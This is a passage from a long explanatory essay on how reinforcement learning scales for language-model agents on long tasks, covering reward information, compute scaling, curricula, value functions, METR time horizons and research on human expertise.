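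But GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same value of A, so it doesn't identify which step mattered. It also learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same result. At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success.

Li and colleagues found that training with group averages could still collapse after hundreds of steps, with a sudden surge in the size of the updates. They replaced the plain average with one that gives more weight to attempts in which the model had been less sure of its tokens so far. With 4 attempts per problem, this matched the results of 32 attempts and used over 65% fewer tokens. So part of the noise comes from how the method uses the reward, and better methods can remove that part. A value function can reduce the noise further, though it introduces errors of its own. Averaging over more parallel attempts can also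 reduce it but takes more computation.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates how little information a successful training run receives. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, on about 5.3 million attempts. The rewards supplied at most one bit per attempt, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. At 3 bits per token, pretraining supplies as much in 1.8 million tokens, about a dozen novels, but that much extra text probably wouldn't teach a model to reason.

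Reinforcement learning can bring large gains in a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Sometimes gains are visible after as few as ten, whereas ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. If bits per token were all that mattered, pretraining would gain more per update than reinforcement learning.

The likely explanation is that the reward's few bits all concern the goal, while most of pretraining's bits concern something else. A programmer's bug fix shows where the fault was, but also how that programmer names variables and words comments. Next-token prediction gives all of this equal weight. For a learner that only needs to fix the bug, most of it is noise that can obscure the useful part. A pass or fail result contains far less information, but all of it is about whether the fix worked.

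Supporters of this explanation point out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts tends to work less well than reinforcement learning on the same attempts. By the bit count, imitation should do much better, because it gives a signal on every token. The difference must therefore lie in the objective and not in the data.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two methods can be nearly the same. If the reward is 1 or 0 and no group average is subtracted from it, the policy-gradient formula only makes every token of the successful attempts more likely, as fine-tuning on those attempts does. If the model also makes fresh attempts after each update, both methods push the weights in the same direction. The advantage of reinforcement learning must then come from other differences, such as learning from failures or using fresher attempts.

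*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that avoids this problem. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps making new attempts. Details unrelated to success vary at random between attempts, so their effects cancel out, while whatever leads to success recurs and its effects add up. A fixed set of worked solutions repeats the same incidental details every time, with nothing to mark them as incidental. Such noisy updates can still work because the noise has no consistent direction.

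To test how little a model needs to absorb, Morris and colleagues froze a model's 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) that adjust it. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it to 83%. Some of the gain may come from giving answers in the expected form, because the model scored 88% on GSM8K before this training in another of the paper's set-ups. But the average over six mathematics tests in that set-up also rose, from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% after training all the weights.

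Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving mathematics problems, so the model must have had most of the ability already, and the rewards selected it. Morris and colleagues note that this family of models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

The same account suggests why reinforcement learning produces uneven abilities. Late in pretraining, a model stops improving when the remaining learning signal is too weak to stand out from the noise. If developers then make the updates smaller, the noise averages out and the model improves quickly before levelling off again. Reinforcement learning may have a similar effect on one kind of task because it provides a signal only for that task. This is an analogy, though, and nobody has shown that the two improvements work the same way inside the network.

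A few bits are enough only if the model is already close to having the skill. Learning a language from passes and fails would take far more. The early game-playing agents, which started from random weights, needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn both to see and to act from the same sparse rewards. This is also a reason to train models on records of agents at work before reinforcement learning begins, since doing so raises the pass rate and leaves less to learn from rewards.

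In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to test the role of the base model. They pretrained models of up to a billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then trained them on puzzles with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Models with little pretraining gained little from the rewards. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened good moves that the model was already likely to choose. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened some wrong moves that were already likely. So a base model can be strong enough to learn from rewards without already being likely to choose the right answer.

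Ord's count of bits still holds, but it doesn't imply that a model must be slow to learn a particular task. Ord's best guess was that the shortage of bits would limit the breadth of what a model learns. Pretraining on text improves a model at thousands of things its developers never thought about, while reinforcement learning mainly improves the skills they chose to train.

How much an agent can learn from pass-or-fail results on long tasks depends largely on what it lacks. A modest number of results may be enough to teach it a better habit, such as checking its work before moving on. But one bit per attempt can't teach it how an unfamiliar industry works, so it would have to learn that from text or from what it sees during the attempt.

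### How fast do the returns diminish?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares spending more computation on a reasoning model's reinforcement learning during training with spending more on inference, by letting the finished model write more tokens before it answers. Ord's main evidence is a pair of graphs that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, showing AIME scores against computation on a logarithmic scale. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning.

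The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, against 100 times more inference. The reinforcement learning figure is sensitive to small differences in how the graph is read. If each hundredfold increase added exactly 33 points, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times more.

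Ord checks the estimate against OpenAI's later models. On another version of AIME, the training curve for o1 and o3 rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold, which fits the estimate well. GPT-5 also matched o3 on two other tests with about a third as many tokens. This fits the estimate if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but Ord infers the tenfold figure from the pattern, so the GPT-5 result is weak confirmation.

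If the estimate is right, reinforcement learning was good value only while it was a small part of training. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two stages cost the same, as a chart from xAI suggested for its Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase makes training as a whole 5.5 times as expensive. Ord also estimates that reinforcement learning would have to increase a millionfold to match the benefit of 100 times more pretraining, which was roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next.

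The shortage of bits doesn't neatly explain the flatter curve. If reinforcement learning always got 10,000 times less information from the same computation, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic graph but be just as steep. For the curve to be flatter, the disadvantage has to grow during training.

Longer attempts could increase the computation each update needs. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, the length of the model's attempts rose roughly in proportion to the number of updates. At that rate, total computation rises with the square of the number of updates, so 100 times more computation allows only ten times more updates. This would make the curve half as steep as pretraining's, whereas Ord's figures make it a third as steep. Developers could then partly remedy the problem by limiting the length of attempts.

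Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises treating the 10,000 figure with caution. The figure rests on slopes read from a few points, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. Epoch AI also criticizes the o1 graphs for having no numbers on the computation axis, though Ord reproduces a version with them.

The stronger criticism is that the slope depends on the algorithm. Epoch AI cites Khatri and colleagues, whose improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although they used much less computation than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in computation needed for the same gain, so a 10,000-fold increase becomes a 100-fold one. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the cost.

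Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer outputs, which cost money every time someone uses the model. But Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December.

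*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and batch size rise predictably with computation, which should make larger runs easier to plan. This bears on the estimate only indirectly, because it doesn't give an exchange rate between training and inference.

In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a roughly fixed amount to the score, as in the o1 graph. The amount was larger for models with more pretraining, so there may be no single rate of improvement that applies to all models. They calculate from their fitted curves that the best share of computation to devote to reinforcement learning rises from about 20% to 28% as total computation grows.

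That is compatible with Ord's estimate. If every tenfold increase in compute for either stage adds a fixed number of points, and reinforcement learning adds a third as many as pretraining, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning is 25%. The chess models were tiny by commercial standards, though, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The straight lines in these graphs can't continue forever, because no model can score above 100%. Khatri and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. They also varied how long the model could write. Raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed learning at first, as expected from the bit count, but the model trained on longer attempts eventually overtook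 the other.

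## What happens in experiments when tasks get longer?

An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. It completes 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. So a long task gives few bits of information per attempt and may give almost no successes to learn from.

By the same arithmetic, the number of steps an agent can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. That comes to 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that a small improvement on single steps can therefore produce a large improvement on long tasks. Its experiments gave models the plan and all the knowledge a long task required, so the models only had to carry it out. Larger models still did so correctly for far more turns.

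Repairing mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps, fixing nine in ten mistakes has the same effect as cutting the error rate to 0.1%. If it notices every mistake immediately and can undo it, a 1,000-step task takes about 1,010 steps on average.

Some mistakes cannot be undone, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions, of which only two changed anything in the outside world. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The paper also notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a long record is often a sign of trouble and a poor measure of how long the task had to be.

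The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors are independent. Researchers have recently tested how well this describes language models.

### Changing only the length

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of length. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that share the same decision rules and differ only in how many actions they require. They used Sudoku, where the number of empty cells sets the length; Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. According to a summary on labindex, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the researchers checked their findings on a model with 4 billion weights and on the commercial models GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

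Making the puzzles longer was enough on its own to make performance collapse during training. Kim and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment and to the difficulty of finding a success at all. For example, if a half-trained agent fills each cell correctly 90% of the time, it completes 7% of puzzles with 25 empty cells but only 0.9% of those with 45.

Shortening the horizon helped. One method let the agent fill several cells per action, and another rewarded it for reaching subgoals. WisPaper's summary of the study, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), gives the example of completing one of the nine small squares. An agent that fills several cells at once must still get every cell right, so its better results suggest that part of the difficulty comes from the number of separate turns. When the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again, training eventually collapsed.

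Models trained with shortened horizons also did better on tasks longer than any they had trained on, which the paper calls horizon generalisation. According to WisPaper, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. This is roughly what the compounding calculation predicts. If an agent completes 90% of 25-cell puzzles and further steps are no harder, it should complete about 83% of 45-cell ones. But the model did not generalise well to puzzles that required a new solving technique. The experiment supports the view that reliability carries over from short tasks to long ones, but it does not show whether an agent can learn skills that only long tasks require.

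Length generalisation can also fail. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) fine-tuned the same small model on worked examples of four-step office-style workflows until it completed all of them. It then completed 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step ones. Compounding errors were only part of the cause, because even when given a correct history, the model chose the right action after the fourth step only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in sixteen-step tasks. The later steps were unfamiliar, and longer tasks left more files and results to keep track of. Training directly on longer tasks improved the results.

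This model imitated examples, whereas Kim and colleagues' model learned from its own attempts. That may explain some of the difference, because learning from attempts gives a model practice at dealing with its own mistakes. The tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show whether the training method mattered.

Several groups now lengthen training tasks gradually. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that can take more than 12 hours to finish. Training on complete attempts would be too slow, so the developers start with a short time limit and raise it in stages. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) adjusts the limit automatically based on how the agent's recent attempts went. However, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found diminishing returns from longer training examples. Agents trained on all the short examples and then on a selected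 half of the long ones became more reliable than agents trained on all the long ones.

### Building long problems out of short ones

Long training problems are scarce, so in *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained together short ones, which are plentiful, so that each answer feeds into the next question. In one example, a babysitter earns $10, which sets the price of a wallet in the second question at $100. The buyer is $5 short, which sets the length of the letters James writes in the third question at five pages. The model then has to work out how many pages he writes in a year, and it is rewarded only for the final answer, 1,040.

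The questions came from GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion weights, first on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, with 200 updates at each stage. The table compares its accuracy with what the compounding calculation predicts from its 82.8% accuracy on single questions.

| Questions in the chain | Predicted if errors were independent | Before training | After the curriculum |
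|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 57% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 47% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 39% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

The figure of 37.8% comes from a model that had trained on chains of up to three questions.

Before training, the model did far worse on chained problems than its accuracy on single questions would suggest. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long problems require extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Chaining may also have lowered accuracy by putting unusual numbers into everyday stories, which can make the arithmetic harder regardless of the problem's length. The researchers checked that types and units matched, but this doesn't guarantee easy numbers.

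The order of training made a large difference. Training only on single questions raised accuracy on chains of two to just 39.4% and did not improve accuracy on longer chains. Training only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths with the same amount of computation, did not improve it either. At a pass rate of 3.6%, about 44% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success if all the problems were equally hard. So the model received some reward on long chains from the start, but apparently too little to make progress.

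With the curriculum, each stage prepared the model for the next. Training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had practised on any chains of four. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a curriculum reduces the number of samples needed from exponential in the length of the chain to polynomial. For example, if an untrained model gets each link right half the time, it completes a chain of 20 about once in a million attempts. A model that has mastered chains of 19 has only one new link to learn, so it succeeds about half the time.

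The gains extended beyond chained word problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a much harder math competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%. The gain averaged less than two questions out of 30, but the model had trained only on school-level material. It also still outperformed the other versions when each had 128 attempts per problem, which is evidence against the idea that training had only made it more likely to give answers it could already find.

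Chained arithmetic leaves out much of what makes long projects difficult. The problem is already divided into ordered steps, nothing changes between questions, and there are no long waits for an answer. The model only has to carry one number forward, and what it learns from a question about babysitting wages doesn't help it understand one about letters. Even without these difficulties, the trained model failed on nine out of ten chains of five questions. The experiment shows that short problems can teach a model to carry out a longer plan, but it doesn't test whether the model can make one.

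### Value functions and accumulated error

A learner can also shorten the horizon by using a value function to update before the episode ends. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the learner corrects one estimate using another.

Q-learning, a widely used method of this kind, estimates the value of each action in each situation. Its update rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

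where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation. The method is off-policy, meaning it can learn from records of any agent's behaviour, including its own from long ago. The methods that dominate language-model training are mostly on-policy and need fresh attempts from the current model. Reusing data can save a great deal of experience. Seohong Park's *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) gives the example of a robot dog that learned to walk from scratch in 20 minutes of real time.

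But errors in the estimates accumulate. If ten actions are equally good and the estimates are slightly wrong, the highest estimate will usually be too high, and the update uses that one. The error then enters the estimate for the previous situation, where a new error is added to it. If every update target is 0.01 too high, the total error can grow to 0.01/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this is 1, as large as the reward for success. With γ = 0.999, which an agent would need to look a thousand steps ahead, it is 10.

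Park and colleagues tested whether more data would solve the problem. They used simulated robot tasks that took more than 1,000 steps, such as arranging cubes and steering a humanoid through a maze. The datasets contained up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size. To isolate the effect of task length, they made sure the data covered what the agent needed to know, and they gave the agent the exact state of the simulation. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below the best possible.

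The four failures don't by themselves show that bootstrapping was at fault, because one of the methods, behavioural cloning, only imitates the data, and another learns from complete records without bootstrapping step by step. Stronger evidence is that shortening the horizon helped, while larger models, longer training and different settings didn't. One way to shorten the horizon is to add up the actual rewards over *n* steps before relying on an estimate. In the example above with γ = 0.999, using ten steps at a time cuts the maximum error from 10 to about 1. Methods that split the problem between a high-level and a low-level policy worked better still.

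Park cautions that most of these techniques only reduce the problem by a constant factor. Ten-step updates may make a 1,000-step task manageable, but the difficulty returns at 10,000 steps. In 2025, Park judged that Q-learning didn't yet scale to problems with more than about 100 meaningful decisions, and that solving them would take a better algorithm.

Language agents have a different version of the problem. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, so it in effect uses the same expected result for every step. *From Outcomes to Actions* argues that this works for single answers but becomes inaccurate over long interactions. Suppose half of all attempts to fix a bug succeed. An agent that has already found the fault may have a 90% chance of success, so if the attempt succeeds, its remaining steps deserve only 0.1 of credit. GRPO gives them 0.5, before any rescaling. A good value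 function would correct this, and the paper reports that methods without one struggle as interactions get longer.

Learning value functions off-policy saves the most experience in robotics, but it has had little testing on language agents. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says that nobody has yet trained language models this way. That seems slightly too strong, since *Elastic Horizon* cites an earlier method, ArCHer, that combines off-policy learning at a higher level with on-policy training of individual tokens.

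### Reusing old attempts

A simpler way to save experience is to train on each attempt more than once. Language-model training normally uses an attempt for one update and then discards it. The survey attributes this partly to the ease of producing new attempts, since a language model can usually do so just by running. That reason gets weaker as tasks get longer. If an attempt takes a week, discarding it after one update is wasteful.

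*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (2026) tested storing a model's recent attempts in a buffer so that training could reuse them. Producing attempts can take over 80% of the computation, according to jianyuh's *RL Experience Replay* (2026). In one set-up, the researchers switched one of the six processors generating attempts to training, which raised the number training from two to three. If training takes 1 unit of computation per update, the total per update falls from 4 units to about 2.7. The model learned slightly less from each update, because some attempts came from older versions of it, but the saving in computation more than made up for this. On mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight model reached the same accuracy with up to 40% less computation. Larger buffers slowed learning but made it more stable.

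Other results are less favourable to simple reuse. *ReFlow* (2026) found that repeating a fixed share of the previous step's attempts could slow learning and lower the final score. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), simple replay gave no consistent gain, while replaying the most informative attempts raised average accuracy by 0.75 percentage points with the same number of training tokens and 14% fewer training problems.

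These savings are useful but modest. Cutting computation by 40% allows about 1.7 times as much training, whereas lengthening episodes from an hour to a month multiplies the waiting time by 720.

### How long are the tasks that agents complete?

The length of tasks that AI agents can complete has nevertheless grown very quickly. METR gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long people take. As a review on emptysqua.re explains, this is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

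P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses one half.

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of 50 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists later figures from METR's data file as of October 2026. The last column shows what the 80% horizon would be if errors occurred at a constant rate, as in the compounding calculation.

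| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every three months, whereas it had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, but even the low end implies a doubling every four and a half months.

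The measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant error rate would give, though for the first two models the difference is within the margin of error. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so models fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones. That variation also makes success on long tasks more likely than the compounding calculation suggests. Opus 4.6 would complete 0.1% of 120-hour tasks at a constant error rate, compared with about 20% on the fitted curve. The 20% figure, however, extrapolates well beyond most of the evidence.

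The exact horizons depend heavily on the analysis. METR (2026) found that correcting one mistake in its fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Doublings may not always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

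METR's latest update is Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks, as well as tasks that depend on judgement, and found that models kept improving at work that can be checked. But when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

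Success rates also seem to be lower in everyday work. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures like these to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. Naam is right that the success rates differ, but OpenAI's had also risen quickly, from 23% and 13% in March.

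A model with a twelve-hour time horizon may not have trained on twelve-hour episodes, because the time a task takes a human and the length of an episode can differ in either direction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for long tasks on records that averaged only 45,000 tokens. Time horizons could therefore have grown even if models trained mostly on short episodes. If developers published episode lengths that confirmed this, the growth would be good evidence for transfer from short tasks to long ones.

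### A barrier or a cost?

For tasks that a computer can reset and check, the evidence suggests that greater length makes learning harder but not impossible. If length itself were a barrier, reordering the training problems or grouping actions together shouldn't help as much as it does. Park's results are the closest to evidence of a barrier, since even a thousand times more data wasn't enough, but the limitation was in a family of algorithms, and modified versions got further.

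Long tasks can still be impractical to learn if the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with their length. At 99% accuracy per step and with no errors corrected, going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 lowers the odds of success from 1 in 23,000 to about 1 in 540 million. A curriculum avoids this only if shorter versions of the task exist and teach most of what the longer ones require. Software tasks seem to meet that condition well, which may be one reason time horizons in software have grown so fast.

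None of these experiments involved a result that took months to arrive, or a career in which the agent needed lessons from one project for the next. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-horizon agents, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer. Without such a theory, success on a twelve-hour programming task is only weak evidence about how an agent would learn to run a company for five years.

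## What do human specialists learn from, and why does it take them years?

People usually take years to learn to run companies, perform surgery or play chess at grandmaster level. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning mostly in chess, music and sport, where skill is easy to measure. Their research gives a rough idea of how much experience a good learner needs and how much of it has to come in a particular order.

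### The ten-year rule

In 1973, the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that nobody had become a chess grandmaster with less than about ten years of intense preparation. They argued that players spend much of that time learning patterns of pieces. A strong player who sees a position from a real game for a few seconds can reconstruct most of it from memory. If the pieces are placed at random, the same player does little better than a novice, so the advantage comes from knowing common arrangements. A computer simulation that Simon helped develop suggested that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

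Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, collected similar figures from other fields. Composers wrote their first outstanding piece about 20 years, on average, after they started studying music. The most important scientists of the nineteenth century published their first work at about 25 and their greatest at about 35.

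The rule has exceptions, such as Magnus Carlsen, who hardly played chess until he was 8 and became a grandmaster at 13. Some researchers think that databases of past games and better training have helped players reach that level sooner.

Competition also partly explains the ten years. The fastest typist at the world championship typed 82 words a minute in 1904 and 147 in 1923, so winning came to require far more skill, although the task was much the same. A grandmaster likewise has to beat people who have also trained for a decade. Becoming good enough to be useful may take much less time.

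### How much does practice explain?

Ericsson and colleagues argued that people don't reach their best performance just by spending time in a field. In one study they cite, typesetters with about ten years' experience raised their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once they could earn a bonus for it. They had apparently stopped improving long before they reached their limit.

On this view, the difference comes from deliberate practice, which means activities designed to improve performance. A teacher usually chooses them to correct a particular weakness, and the learner repeats them many times with immediate feedback. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may see only 5 to 15 pitches, one or two of which test a given weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter gets several hundred chances to hit. Mistakes also have worse consequences in a game or a job than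 in practice, which discourages people from trying new methods there.

In machine-learning terms, batting practice is close to training on very short episodes with a quick reset. Much of the best-documented human expertise therefore comes from short tasks in a well-chosen order. It is weaker evidence of how people learn from projects that run for years.

Ericsson's team asked violinists to estimate how many hours they had practiced. By age 20, the best group had practiced an average of more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. The team concluded that practice could account for most of what people usually attribute to talent.

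Later studies found much more variation. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Expertise*, Gobet summarises his survey with Guillermo Campitelli of 104 Argentinian chess players. Those who had reached master level, a rating well below a grandmaster's, had needed 11,053 hours of practice on average. The fastest took 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, while some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. The players estimated their hours from memory, but faulty memory is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. After three years of serious play, future masters already had higher ratings than weaker players who had practised just as much.

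Starting age mattered too. In the same survey, about one in four players who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 reached international standard, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. These proportions are rough because only about a dozen players in the sample reached that standard.

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies covering about 11,000 people. Differences in practice explained 26% of the variance in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Practice also explained more of the variance in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%). It explained 5% in studies that logged practice as it happened, compared with 20% in studies that relied on interviews.

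The figure for professions is poor evidence that professionals learn almost nothing from practice. It comes from only seven results and 321 people. More importantly, variance measures differences between people. If every surgeon trained for 10,000 hours, training time would explain none of the differences in their skill, yet none of them could operate without it. Defenders of the practice theory also object that such analyses include activities that don't meet the original definition of practice. Still, the wide range of hours in chess shows that two people can need very different amounts of experience to reach the same standard.

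The very best performers do not always specialise early. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had not competed internationally as juniors. Compared with adults just below them, the very best had practised their main field less, practised other fields more when young, and improved more slowly at first. World-class athletes had played two other sports over nine years, on average. At age 14, the chess players who ranked in the world's top three as adults had been 62 rating points behind those who ranked fourth to tenth as adults.

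These comparisons don't show that early specialisation is harmful. An 18% chance of competing internationally is far higher than an ordinary child's, and the chess comparison covers only 24 players. Coaches may also keep early stars in their squads because of past results, which would put more of them just below the top. But the review makes it hard to argue that spending as many hours as possible on one thing from childhood is the surest way to the top.

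### How much data does a specialist take in?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to around 200 million by adulthood. At that rate, 10,000 hours of specialising adds about 20 million words, a tenth as many.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits per second. For example, an advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorise it first, and one record-holder took in the cube's 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second.

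Ten thousand hours is 36 million seconds. At 10 bits per second, that is 360 million bits, or 45 megabytes. The table shows how much the result depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Rate | Total over 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Words in an average waking hour | 2,000 an hour | 20 million words |
| Words in continuous speech | 9,600 an hour | 96 million words |
| Information people act on | 10 bits per second | 45 megabytes |
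| Information taken in by reading | 28–45 bits per second | 126–203 megabytes |
| Raw signals from the senses | about 1 billion bits per second | 4.5 million gigabytes |

The number of hours is also uncertain. If we use the range of hours that Gobet reports for chess masters, the estimate of 20 million words becomes a range of 6 million to 47 million.

Counting words leaves out everything that isn't language, such as what a surgeon feels through an instrument or what a violinist hears. It also assumes that an hour of study contains as many words as an average waking hour, although reading or lectures would contain far more and chess practice far fewer. And it leaves out the 200 million words the specialist encountered before starting to specialize, without which they couldn't follow a textbook.

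The figure of 45 megabytes leaves out some of what people take in and do. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate of 10 bits per second covers only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key to press but not how hard to press it. Zheng and Meister's measurements for reading are three to four times higher. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate also omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. He did accept the estimate for conscious tasks, so the omission matters less for a lawyer than for a gymnast.

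Zheng and Meister doubt that unconscious learning adds much. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains partly rewired to match. The kittens saw only a 40-degree range of angles instead of the usual 180, and learning that restriction perfectly means gaining only about two bits of information. They also calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second day and night for a century would collect less than 4 gigabytes.

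What the kittens learned contained little information, but they may have needed to see much more than that to learn it. Similarly, a doctor may need to follow hundreds of patients to find out whether one treatment works better than another, even though the answer is one bit. So 45 megabytes is a reasonable estimate of what a specialist could consciously note over 10,000 hours, but the specialist's brain may have used far more data.

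The amount that stays in memory may be even smaller. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that an average adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about English, or 1.6 megabytes, most of it the meanings of words. Simon and Chase thought that a chess master's knowledge was about the size of an adult's vocabulary. If that is right, a master keeps only 3% or 4% of the 45 megabytes, although neither estimate is precise enough to rely on heavily.

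### What else fills the years?

Learning takes ten years partly because of fatigue. People can keep up deliberate practice for only a few hours a day, and 10,000 hours over ten years comes to 2.7 hours a day. Someone who could practise for 16 hours a day would finish in under two years.

Human learning also takes time because it depends partly on sleep. The brain strengthens and reorganises recent memories during sleep, and people usually remember more if they spread the same amount of study over several days. This delay comes from how the brain stores memories rather than from the subject being learned, so a learner that stored memories differently might not need a night between chess lessons.

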